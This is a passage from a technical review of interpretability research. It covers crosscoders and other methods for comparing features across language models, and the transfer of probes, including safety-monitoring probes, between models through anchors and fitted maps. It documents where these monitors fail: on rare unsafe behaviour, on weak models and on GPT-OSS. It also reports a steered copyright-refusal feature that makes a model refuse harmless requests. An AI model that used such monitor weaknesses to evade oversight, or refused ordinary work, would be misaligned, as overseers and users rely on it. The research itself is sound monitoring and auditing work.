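Very rare features can also match by chance. Mamba has about 590,000 features to search. Suppose a Pythia feature is active on only 4 of the 1 million tokens, and every Mamba feature is active on 4 tokens at random. About nine Mamba features would then share a token with it, each with a correlation of roughly 0.25. For features active on 1,000 tokens, the best chance correlation would be only about 0.01. Shuffling one model's tokens would reveal this problem, but the neuron comparison can't, because neurons are active on most tokens.

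A September 2026 comparison of Mamba-130m with the smaller Pythia-70m, on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text, reports a much closer match. It scores two features by the number of tokens on which both are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. By this measure, 99.98% of Mamba's features scored near the top of the observed range, which is not necessarily near 1. The comparison has no second seed or neuron baseline, the controls that make the earlier result interpretable. Pythia's dictionary also had 32,768 entries and Mamba's only 12,288, which gave each Mamba feature more candidates to match. The near-perfect rate is hard to believe because two dictionaries for the same model averaged 0.81, although on a different measure.

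The remaining 0.02% amounts to two or three features. One responded to web addresses, times of day and hyphens. This might mean that Mamba has to store unusual formatting in shared entries to save room in its state, but a small dictionary alone could cause the same mixture.

Two models with the same features may still move information around differently. Wang and colleagues studied how a transformer and a Mamba model complete a repeated phrase. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", a good model predicts "Lovelace" (assuming each name is one token). In a transformer, one attention head brings information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace", and a second head retrieves it when "Ada" comes up again. Mamba has no attention heads, but the researchers found a similar procedure when they swapped in activations from altered texts. A short convolution in layer 17 combines the two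 names, and the model writes them into its recurrent state one token after "Lovelace". The researchers don't know why this delay exists, but because of it, an auditor who reads both models at the same token may find the information in one and miss it in the other.

### One dictionary for two models

Matching separate dictionaries mixes two kinds of disagreement, that between the models and that between training runs of the SAE. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by training one dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. For models A and B with activations x and y on the same token, it computes a single list of feature activities:

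f = ReLU(W_A x + W_B y + b)

It then rebuilds each model's activation with its own directions:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴬ  and  ŷ = Σ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

Leaving out the decoders' offsets again, the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

The penalty multiplies a feature's activity by the lengths of its directions, so the crosscoder can't lower the penalty by making activities tiny and directions huge. The two models can have different widths, and a feature can point in unrelated directions in each. It counts as one feature only because it is active on the same tokens.

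If a feature helps to rebuild only model A, training should shrink dᵢᴮ to zero, so the lengths of the two directions seem to show whether a feature is shared. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it, using a dictionary of 1 million features. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the others shared. The directions in the two models were closely aligned for almost all shared features, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

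Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning. Lindsey and colleagues presented the work as a preliminary note, and called the picture mixed.

### Exclusive features that are in both models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the clean separation into three groups comes largely from the loss. They repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. To sort the features, they used

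Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖))

This value is 1 if the base direction has zero length and 0.5 if both directions are equally long. They called features above 0.9 "chat-only", and their L1-trained crosscoder had 3,176 of them.

The penalty can make a feature look chat-only even though the base model has it too. Suppose a concept has strength 3 in the chat model and 1.4 in the base model whenever it occurs, and λ is 3. The crosscoder subtracts λ/2 = 1.5 from each, by the same calculation as for a single SAE feature. The chat contribution drops to 1.5 and the base contribution to zero. The feature then gets the maximum Δ of 1, although the concept is almost half as strong in the base model as in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

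The other fault, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same tokens. In both cases the total is λf(‖d^chat‖ + ‖d^base‖). Nothing in the loss favours the shared feature, so one concept can appear as two apparent differences between the models. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

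To detect both faults, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of its chat contribution that best fits each model's real activations h:

β = argmin Σ ‖β f(x) d^chat − h(x)‖²

The ratio of β for the base model to β for the chat model is near zero for a real difference and near one for a feature the models share equally. In the example above, the ratio would be 1.4/3, or about 0.47, if nothing else in the activations lies along that direction. The researchers then fitted the feature separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activations and to the reconstruction error. After complete shrinkage, the feature appears in the error, while after latent decoupling it appears in the reconstruction, because other features have supplied it.

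Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these checks. The correction replaces the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, under which the crosscoder keeps only the nk strongest feature activities in a batch of n texts and sets the others to zero. Training no longer penalizes the length of a direction, so weak directions can survive. Duplicates are discouraged because they take up two of the nk places where one shared feature would take up one. With this rule, the chat-only features showed almost no complete shrinkage, and their scores for latent decoupling no longer overlapped with those of shared features. The chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several triggers for refusing a request.

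Latent scaling can't directly compare models of different design. It multiplies a direction from the chat model and compares the result with activations from the base model. This works only because fine-tuning largely preserves the coordinates. Comparing Llama and Qwen would first require a way to translate directions from one model to the other.

### A section reserved for each model

Crosscoders can also compare models that are not versions of each other. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on three models of increasing size in a preliminary experiment. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports the first use of crosscoders to find differences between models with different architectures. All four of its models are transformers, so "cross-architecture" here means different widths, depths and tokenizers.

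They used BatchTopK from the start but met a different problem. A standard crosscoder lowers its loss most by finding features that help to rebuild both models, so it learns exclusive ones late or not at all. Between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it produced practically no features with a direction of length zero in either model. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) instead divides the dictionary in advance. Of its 131,072 features, 90% are shared, 5% serve only model A and 5% only model B. Its loss is

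‖x − x̂(shared and A's own)‖² + ‖y − ŷ(shared and B's own)‖² + α · (auxiliary loss)

The auxiliary loss revives features that no longer respond to any input. A feature in A's section receives no training signal from B's errors, so training does not push it to become shared.

The division also means that a DFC assigns some 6,500 exclusive features to each model, even if the two models are identical. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one side. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually also produced more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for safety work, because later tests can remove a false alarm but can't recover a feature that the crosscoder missed.

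Training required pairs of activations for the same piece of text, even though the models cut text into different tokens. If one model has "1989" as a single token and the other has "198" and "9", the alignment works like this:

1. Compare the text of the next token in each model. "1989" and "198" differ.
2. Add the next token on the side with the shorter text, which gives "198" plus "9".
3. Compare again. The texts now match.
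4. Keep the activation of the last token on each side, here "1989" and "9".

The procedure drops the activation at "198", assuming that the activation at "9" represents the meaning of the whole number. In checks on 1,000 texts for each pair of models, it completely aligned more than 99% of the texts. Curly quotation marks, emoji and other special characters caused most of the failures. The crosscoders then trained on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from near the middle of the models, half from web pages and half from chats.

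Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The researchers picked features whose descriptions suggested a difference in behaviour and tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of a feature's direction in a model's activations while it writes.

| Model | Feature | When added | When subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
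| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda-like answers | A more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square, which the model otherwise refuses to discuss |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Strong claims of American superiority | No interpretable change |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Copyright refusal | Refuses harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe | Attempts texts it would otherwise decline, mostly inventing them |

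For the two political features, Claude also rated answers to 30 prompts at several steering strengths. The ratings changed strongly in the model that had the feature and hardly at all in the other. Qwen also had narrower features for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect political differences, but not the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is the better example of a discovery.

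Steering shows that a feature affects behaviour, but not that the other model lacks it. To test whether the other model lacks it, the researchers fitted a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered the other model with the result. Claude rated the similarity of the two models' behaviour from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. All the features in the table scored 5. In a larger sample, DFC features reached the top score more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. However, a feature can also score 5 because the map translates its direction badly. This is a particular risk for rare features, which contribute little to the error that the map minimises.

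Even a correct score of 5 would describe only how the models represent a concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may well know what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is without having a single direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

The features also vary between training runs. With three random seeds, the broad Chinese Communist Party feature appeared every time, but American exceptionalism and the narrower Chinese features appeared in only two of the three. The researchers found a similar party-alignment feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which they compared with GPT-OSS-20B, but that model is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is hardly an independent replication. Most features in the exclusive sections matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only as a first screen. An auditor could use it to decide what to test, but a missing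 feature would not be evidence that two models behave alike.

### Larger samples from vision

Comparing two or three language models can't establish that a feature is universal, meaning that it recurs across networks in general. The largest samples come from image networks. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Chen and Bonner studied more than 200,000 dimensions, which are the principal components of each layer's activations. For each dimension, they trained linear regressions to predict its value on an image from the activations of each of the other networks in the group, then averaged the regressions' accuracy on new images. A dimension scores near 1 if it can be predicted accurately from every other network.

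They did this for 20 networks that differed only in their seed, 19 that differed in design and 9 that differed in their training task. In all three groups, most dimensions scored near zero and a small subset scored very high, including in the deepest layers. Since networks that differed only in their seed also had mostly unshared dimensions, low scores between designs are not by themselves evidence that design matters. Counting dimensions also gives one with hardly any variance the same weight as a leading one, so having mostly unshared dimensions doesn't mean that most of what the networks represent is unshared.

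Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, because filters with random weights still pass on regularities in the images. Brain scans of people looking at the same pictures predicted the trained networks' shared dimensions much better than the untrained networks', which suggests that training produced something beyond these regularities.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what the universal dimensions contain and which networks have them. Their preprint covers 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers, and 22,248 photographs of objects in 1,854 categories. Bonner is a co-author of both studies, so they don't come from wholly separate groups. The method avoids matching coordinates:

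1. For each model, compute the similarity of every two images, exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where z is an image's activation in the second-to-last layer and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.
2. Approximate this table S by WWᵀ, where W has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a dimension, and its entries state how strongly each image belongs to it.
3. Pair the 50 dimensions of one model with those of another, one to one, so that the total squared cosine similarity is as high as possible.
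4. Average each dimension's similarity to its partners in the other 161 models, and correct for the similarity that remains after shuffling the images.

The corrected scores for the 8,100 dimensions ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on a single model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of what was possible. Human raters looked at the top images for 1,059 of the dimensions and found no common theme in 78% of the least universal ones, compared with 4% of the most universal. The universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by meaning, such as animals or food. But they contributed no more to a model's overall similarity structure than the others, so an auditor who studied only universal dimensions would miss much of each model.

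To find out what makes dimensions universal, Mahner and colleagues averaged the scores within each model and compared models that differed in one respect.

| What varied | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 162 | Correlation 0.08 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | Correlation −0.04 |
| Design | 64 | No significant effect |
| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 | No significant effect |
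| Type of self-supervised training | 10 | No significant effect after correction (p = 0.065) |
| Training with or without captions | 9 | No significant effect |
| Visual task | 23 | Strong effect |

They conclude that differences in design, objective, training data and size do not explain universality. The evidence is good for size and accuracy and reasonable for design, though the confidence interval for design extends to 29% of the variance. The tests of training objectives involve so few models that they could easily miss a real effect, and the effects they estimated were large. The one clear exception is that, among networks with the same design and data, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image.

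Training data can also matter when it is narrow enough. In a separate comparison of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. A fairer summary might be that design makes little difference among networks that learn broad tasks from varied images.

Averages per model also don't show whether designs differ in which dimensions they share. Convolutional networks make up 61% of the sample, so a dimension that only they have could still get a fairly high score. The ranking of scores stayed similar when the researchers left out whole families of models (correlation 0.83), so such dimensions are unlikely to explain the high scores in general. No comparable study exists for language models, and the evidence on state-space language models still comes from a few small networks trained on the same text.

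## Can a probe built for one model be used on another?

A probe built for one model won't automatically work on another, even if the two have learned many of the same features, because their coordinates don't correspond. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are a good test case because they have the same width and depth, so a probe built for one can at least be applied to the other.

In the preprint *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research trained probes on one model to predict answers to multiple-choice trivia questions, then applied them unchanged to another. The average AUROC was 48.0%, slightly below chance. Results for single datasets and tasks ranged from 19.6% to 69.5%. A probe can score far below chance because its direction overlaps with the relevant direction in the other model only by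 accident, and the overlap can be positive or negative.

When Bakker and Louizos instead described each input by its distances to a fixed set of reference inputs, the average for the same two models rose to 94.0%.

### Distances to shared anchors

The reference inputs are called anchors, and an input's relative representation is the list of its distances to them. Moschella and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 for encoders, which are networks that turn an input into a vector. They reused classifiers and decoders, without retraining them, across networks with different seeds and designs. Bakker and Louizos asked whether the method also works for language models, and for properties of a model's own behaviour as well as its input.

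The two tiny models whose activations differ by a 90-degree rotation show why a probe built for one model might work on another. Suppose the French and English questions are the anchors, and distance is the angle between two activations.

| Sentence | Angle to the French question | Angle to the English question |
|---|---|---|
| French question | 0° | 127° |
| French statement | 53° | 180° |
| English question | 127° | 0° |
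| English statement | 180° | 53° |

These angles are the same in both models, so a probe that subtracts the first angle from the second gives every French sentence 127 and every English one −127 in both. The probe on raw coordinates had fallen to chance accuracy.

The full method works like this:

1. Choose the anchors from the training data. Bakker and Louizos used 300 for trivia and mathematics and 600 for safety.
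2. Run the source model on the anchors and save the residual stream after every layer.
3. Join the vectors from all layers end to end. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per anchor.
4. Do the same for each training input, and compute its angle to every anchor, arccos(u · v / (‖u‖‖v‖)). Each input now has 300 or 600 numbers, whatever the model's width and depth.
5. Standardise these numbers and train a linear probe on them, using labels from the source model. Then freeze both the probe and the standardisation.
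6. Run the target model on the same anchors once, without labels. From then on, the angles for any new input to the target go straight into the frozen probe.

Joining the layers means that nobody has to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. It doesn't treat the layers equally, though. The cosine between two joined vectors is

cos(u, v) = Σ ‖uₗ‖‖vₗ‖ cos(uₗ, vₗ) / (‖u‖‖v‖)

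where l runs over the layers. Bakker and Louizos did not rescale the layers first, so those with the longest activations dominate the result. Still, single layers chosen on validation data did not do consistently better.

Replacing 131,072 numbers with a few hundred angles reduces performance little, if at all. When trained and tested on the same model, anchored probes scored within 1.6 points of ordinary single-layer probes on trivia and safety, and 3.9 points higher on mathematics. Varying the number of anchors from 100 to 400 made little difference, except on one trivia task, where fewer anchors did slightly better.

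Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles, but uneven stretching does not, so the method depends on the models having similar geometry. The research on convergence found that models match much more closely in which inputs are neighbours than in exact distances. The method still works, probably because the probe adds up hundreds of angles. If the differences between models are scattered across pairs of inputs, many of them will cancel in the sum.

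### How much performance carries over

Bakker and Louizos tested four kinds of prediction:

- **The model's answer.** The probe reads the last token of a trivia question and predicts which option the model will choose.
- **The correct answer.** The probe reads the same activation but predicts which option is right.
- **Safety.** The model responds to a prompt, a separate classifier (Llama-Guard-3-8B) labels the response safe or unsafe, and the probe predicts that label from the activations on the response.
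- **Mathematics.** The probe reads the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

The trivia and safety tests used six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Several of these solved too few mathematics problems to be useful, so the mathematics test used four models, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model was used in turn as the target, with the others as sources.

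The share kept is the transferred probe's AUROC above chance, divided by that of an anchored probe trained on the target itself:

share kept = (AUROC of transferred probe − 50%) / (AUROC of target's own probe − 50%)

| Prediction | Target's own probe | Transferred, average source | Transferred, selected source | Share kept, selected source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
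| Correct answer | 93.7% | 88.7% | 89.6% | 90.7% |
| Safety | 91.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Mathematics | 81.8% | 75.2% | 78.0% | 88.1% |

For the last two columns, Bakker and Louizos tested each source probe on the other source models, where they had labels, and used the probe that did best there. This selection needs no labels from the target model, but it needs labels from up to five others. An auditor with labels from only one model should expect results like those in the middle column, where the share kept is about 76% for safety and 79% for mathematics.

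A transferred probe with a good AUROC can also miss many unsafe responses that the target's own probes would catch. On BeaverTails, one of the two safety datasets, the target's own anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe responses while wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones. At the same false-alarm rate, transferred probes caught 55% on average and 64% with a selected source. They catch even this many only if someone has found the right threshold for the target.

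Transferred probes may identify correct answers in large part by detecting which answer the model is about to choose. The six models chose the right option for 95.8% of two-option questions in the science dataset SciQ, 87.4% in the general-knowledge part of MMLU, and 68.8% in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Transferred probes averaged 99.2%, 95.9% and 72.5% on the same datasets. A probe that only detected which letter the model was about to choose would produce much the same pattern, and probes for that choice transfer almost perfectly. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the target model's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.976 with the performance of probes transferred to it. The trivia results are therefore strong evidence that the same method can read a model's choice of answer across these models, but weaker evidence that the models share a signal of truth.

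The results on safety labels also need cautious interpretation. Llama Guard assigns the labels from the text alone, so a probe may only need to recognise what kind of text the model has written. Bakker and Louizos's mathematics result is more striking, because even before the solution was finished, the transferred probes (78.0%) did as well as ordinary probes trained on the target model (77.9%). But some problems are hard for every model, so the probes may partly be detecting how hard the problem is.

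Scores fall further when the dataset changes along with the model. A probe trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, scored 70.5% on another model solving the easier school problems of GSM8K. This was still higher than the 63.0% scored by an ordinary probe that moved between the datasets without changing models. For safety, a probe moved to a new model and dataset scored 79.6% from Toxic-chat, which contains real conversations, to BeaverTails, but only 65.1% in the other direction.

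### Where anchored probes fail

Transfer failed most clearly on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Probes for mathematical correctness from the other models scored 52.4% on it, close to chance. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78.5%, so the information was present. GPT-OSS is the only mixture-of-experts model in that test, so expert routing could be the cause, but its training also differs from that of the others. Routing doesn't block transfer in general, because probes for the correct trivia answer averaged 94.4% on the same model.

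Safety probes also did worse on models from outside the original pool.

| Target | BeaverTails, transferred | BeaverTails, own probe | Toxic-chat, transferred | Toxic-chat, own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 79.2% | 95.1% | 87.6% | 89.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.0% | 85.6% | 72.6% | 86.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5% | 85.2% | 66.9% | 73.1% |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain. GPT-OSS gave unsafe responses to only about 1.5% of those prompts, or roughly three in a test set of 200, and the standard error of its transferred score is 12.6 points. One of the three OLMo test sets contained no unsafe responses.

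Probes also transfer poorly to weak models. On two-option TruthfulQA questions, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, with an average of 46.4%, although a probe trained on that model did well. Llama-3.2-3B itself answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly. If the transferred probes mostly detect the model's own choice, they should score near chance here, because that choice carries little information about the right answer.

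The same explanation fits a test on three Llama models of different sizes. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model to detect correct answers scored 94.8% on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 96.0% scored by the large model's own probe. The large model's probe scored 50.5% on the small model. Developers could save money by collecting labels on a small model, at least for this task, but they can't assume that transfer works both ways.

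Nonlinear probes need an extra step. Small neural networks trained on the angles averaged only 57.7% and 62.9% on the two safety datasets after transfer. The typical size and spread of the angles differed between models, which mattered little for linear probes but badly distorted the networks' scores. Standardising the angles with the target's own anchors, which requires no labels, raised the averages to 76.5% and 78.0%.

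An auditor would like to know in advance whether a transfer will fail, but the similarity scores used to compare whole models were little help in predicting this. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, the agreement between two models' anchor distances had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the AUROC of transferred safety probes. Linear CKA did not predict transfer reliably either.

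This happens even though the models share some geometry. In another test, Bakker and Louizos hid how 600 anchors were paired across two models and tried to recover the pairs using only the distances among the anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes that used the recovered matches scored 79.0%, close to the 83.2% they reached with the true ones. The match rate was much lower for models from different families, at 5.3% and 10.3% on the two datasets. Shared geometry evidently helps transfer, but a single score for the whole arrangement doesn't show whether the models share the part a probe needs.

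### Fitting a map between models

Anchors avoid translating coordinates. The alternative is to learn the translation from texts that both models have processed.

The idea comes from model stitching. Bansal and colleagues (2021) connected the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a simple trained adapter, to find out whether the upper layers could use what the lower ones had computed. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, turned this into a way of moving probes and other tools between language models. They trained two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset) for each pair of models. U maps a smaller model's activation a to a larger model's activation b for the same token, and D maps b back to a. Apart from constant factors, the loss is

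‖U(a) − b‖² + ‖D(b) − a‖² + α‖D(U(a)) − a‖² + α‖U(D(b)) − b‖²

The last two terms train the maps to undo each other, though the maps can't do so perfectly because the larger model has more coordinates. The researchers fixed a layer in the smaller model and chose the layer of the larger one with the highest SVCCA score.

Chen and colleagues then began processing text in one model and finished in the other, and measured the error in predicting the next token.

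| Pair | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 and 160 million parameters | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 and 9 billion parameters | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

The stitched models still predict text reasonably well, so a simple map preserves much of the information the next layers use. But none predicts text better than the smaller model alone. A map from the smaller model to the larger one can't supply what the smaller model never computed, and a map from the larger to the smaller also loses some information.

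Probes transferred more easily. For the Pythia pair, a probe trained on the smaller model's activations was tested on the larger model's activations after they were mapped into the smaller model's space. Across eight classification datasets, it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model. Vectors that steer Gemma towards answering in another language also worked on average after transfer, but they worked well for some languages and hardly at all for the rest.

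Whole sparse autoencoders transferred less well. One moved from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to the 9-billion-parameter one left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% before the move. However, starting from a transferred autoencoder cut the computation needed to train a good one for the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%. In GPT-2, features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Most concepts an auditor looks for are features for meaning, so the successful transfer of one is weak evidence that another will transfer.

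This work appeared at the peer-reviewed conference NeurIPS, but it covers only models from the same family, with the same tokenizer.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

In their preprint *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted maps between different model families. The preprint covers Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They treated probing and steering directions separately because a map has to transform them differently.

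Suppose that maps in both directions fit well, so that

h_B ≈ M h_A + m  and  h_A ≈ N h_B + n

Adding a steering vector δ in model A changes the mapped activation by

M(h_A + δ) + m − (M h_A + m) = Mδ

so steering vectors should move with the forward matrix M. A probe w gives h_A the score w · h_A. Substituting the reverse map gives

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + n) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant

so probes should move with the transpose of the reverse matrix N. If model B were simply model A with its second coordinate multiplied by 10, the steering vector (1, 1) would become (1, 10), because the same change takes a larger push in B. The probe (1, 1) would become (1, 0.1), because the larger values need a smaller weight. The two rules agree only if the map is a rotation.

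Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best for changing it. For example, suppose the average activations of two groups of texts differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each group is 1 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second. If both groups are normally distributed, projecting onto the mean difference (1, 1) gives an AUROC of only 56%, because the second coordinate is so noisy. A probe that gives that coordinate little weight, (1, 0.01), reaches 76%. But if the model's behaviour depends on both coordinates, moving activations along the probe direction changes only about half of what distinguishes the groups, because it barely changes the second coordinate.

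Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance within the groups. A small λ gives more weight to directions with little noise, while a very large λ gives the mean difference. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate within the groups. To compare steering fairly, they set the strength of each push so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

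For truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best near λ = τ in the main experiments, with AUROCs of 96% to 98%. Steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is closer to the mean difference. This gap between the best values for probing and steering appeared in all three models and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's preference for the true answer. In Gemma, the mean difference was a poor probe (59.6%) but still steered the model.

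The sentiment results depended more on the setup. The best probe steered about as well as the mean difference when the probe used whole passages of reviews and the steering started from short excerpts with an added phrase. When the probe and the steering used the same texts, the direction at λ = τ had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

For transfer between models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted the maps on 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text without concept labels. They tested all six source–target pairs on both concepts, for 12 transfers in total.

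| | Probe | Steering with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's own performance kept | 81% to 91% | 44% to 93% |
| Transfers in which it kept the larger share | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Using the wrong rule confirmed that the distinction between the probe rule and the steering rule matters. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their AUROC above chance, and steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule had almost no effect.

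The difference between probes and steering is less certain than it looks in the table. Nine of the 12 transfers were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set beforehand. AUROC also overstates how well the probes transferred, because it changes little near its maximum. When separation is measured as the distance between the groups' average scores, in units of their spread, the probes kept only 65% to 79% of it and did better than steering in nine transfers. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the two concepts, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps. The 12 transfers also involve just three models, so a peculiarity of one model affects many of the results.

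A pure rotation fitted to the same neutral text moved probes about as well as the more flexible maps in 10 of the 12 transfers. The two exceptions were the sentiment probes moved into Gemma. The overall result fits the success of anchors, which also handle differences in rotation but not in stretching.

### Successors of the same model

Moving a probe is much easier when one model was made from the other, because the later model inherits the earlier one's coordinates. Tsatsos took probes for harmful requests from a base model and applied them unchanged to models made from it by distillation or instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). On XSTest, the prompts with misleadingly alarming words, AUROC started between 87.8% and 93.1% and changed by −1.1 to +2.7 points. On a second set of prompts from other sources, it changed by −1.5 to +5.3 points.

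These changes look small for directions that had turned by up to 35 degrees, but AUROC is forgiving. If the two groups' scores are normally distributed with a separation d, measured in units of their spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In the simplest case, with equally round clouds of activations, turning the relevant direction by an angle θ leaves a share cos θ of the separation. The distilled Llama model's own probe reached 93.0%, which corresponds to d = 2.09. A turn of 35 degrees would reduce this to 1.71 and the AUROC to about 88.6%. The transferred probe actually scored 89.7%. In all four families, it kept more separation on the distilled model than the angle predicts, perhaps because some of the rotation went into directions that the probe ignores.

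Distillation turned the harmfulness direction about as much as it turned 38 comparison directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", so the turn wasn't specific to harmfulness. The size of the turn did not predict the change in AUROC, so, as with anchors, measuring the geometry can't replace testing the probe.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher and covers only one distillation recipe, applied to Qwen and Llama base models. Tsatsos cites an exception from earlier work on sparse autoencoders. Kissane and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, but that the same approach did poorly on the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

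Fine-tuning a model can still gradually degrade a probe's performance. Bakker and Louizos trained safety probes on two Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned the models to refuse requests, and retested the probes without retraining them. Probes on angles computed from all layers degraded less than ordinary ones, so anchors may be useful even for an auditor who tracks a single model through updates.

### What each method needs

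| Method | Labels | Texts run through both models | What has to be fitted for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reuse on a successor | From the base model | None | Nothing |
| Anchors | From one source model, or several to select the best source | 300 to 600 | Nothing |
| Fitted map | From the source model | 12,800 in Sadeghi and Becker's study | A map for each pair of models |
| New probe | From the target | None | The probe |

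All four methods require someone to read the target's activations, but they differ in what each party has to share. To fit a map, one party needs activations from both models on the same texts. With anchors, a developer can give an auditor the anchor texts, the probe's weights and the standardisation without revealing the source model's activations. The auditor, or the company that owns the target, can then do the rest on its own machines. This would suit a regulator who wants to apply one probe to the models of several competing companies.

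Fitted maps need slightly more labelled data than they appear to. Sadeghi and Becker chose λ by finding where the target's own probes worked best, which takes labelled data from the target. Without that data, an auditor would have to reuse the source's setting and might lose some accuracy.

None of the methods depends on attention, so an auditor could in principle apply anchors or a fitted map to the residual stream of a state-space model such as Mamba. But Bakker and Louizos tested only transformers and had trouble with one of them, GPT-OSS, so the method may not work on state-space models.

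Labels from the target model are also the only dependable way to detect a failed transfer, since neither anchor distances nor rotation angles reliably predicted failure. Testing a probe takes fewer labels than training one, but even those can be hard to collect when the behaviour is rare. GPT-OSS gave unsafe responses to so few of the BeaverTails prompts that collecting 100 unsafe examples would take nearly 7,000 prompts.

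## Does the same reading mean the same thing in two models?

An AUROC of 94% after transfer doesn't show that a probe score of 0.8 means the same thing in both models, or even that the probe detects the same property in each. Psychologists have the same problem with questionnaires. A question about going to parties may measure sociability among students but mostly health among eighty-year-olds, even though it gives both groups a score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare giving human psychological tests to language models with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may display a number even though there is no heart rate to measure.

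### Measurement invariance

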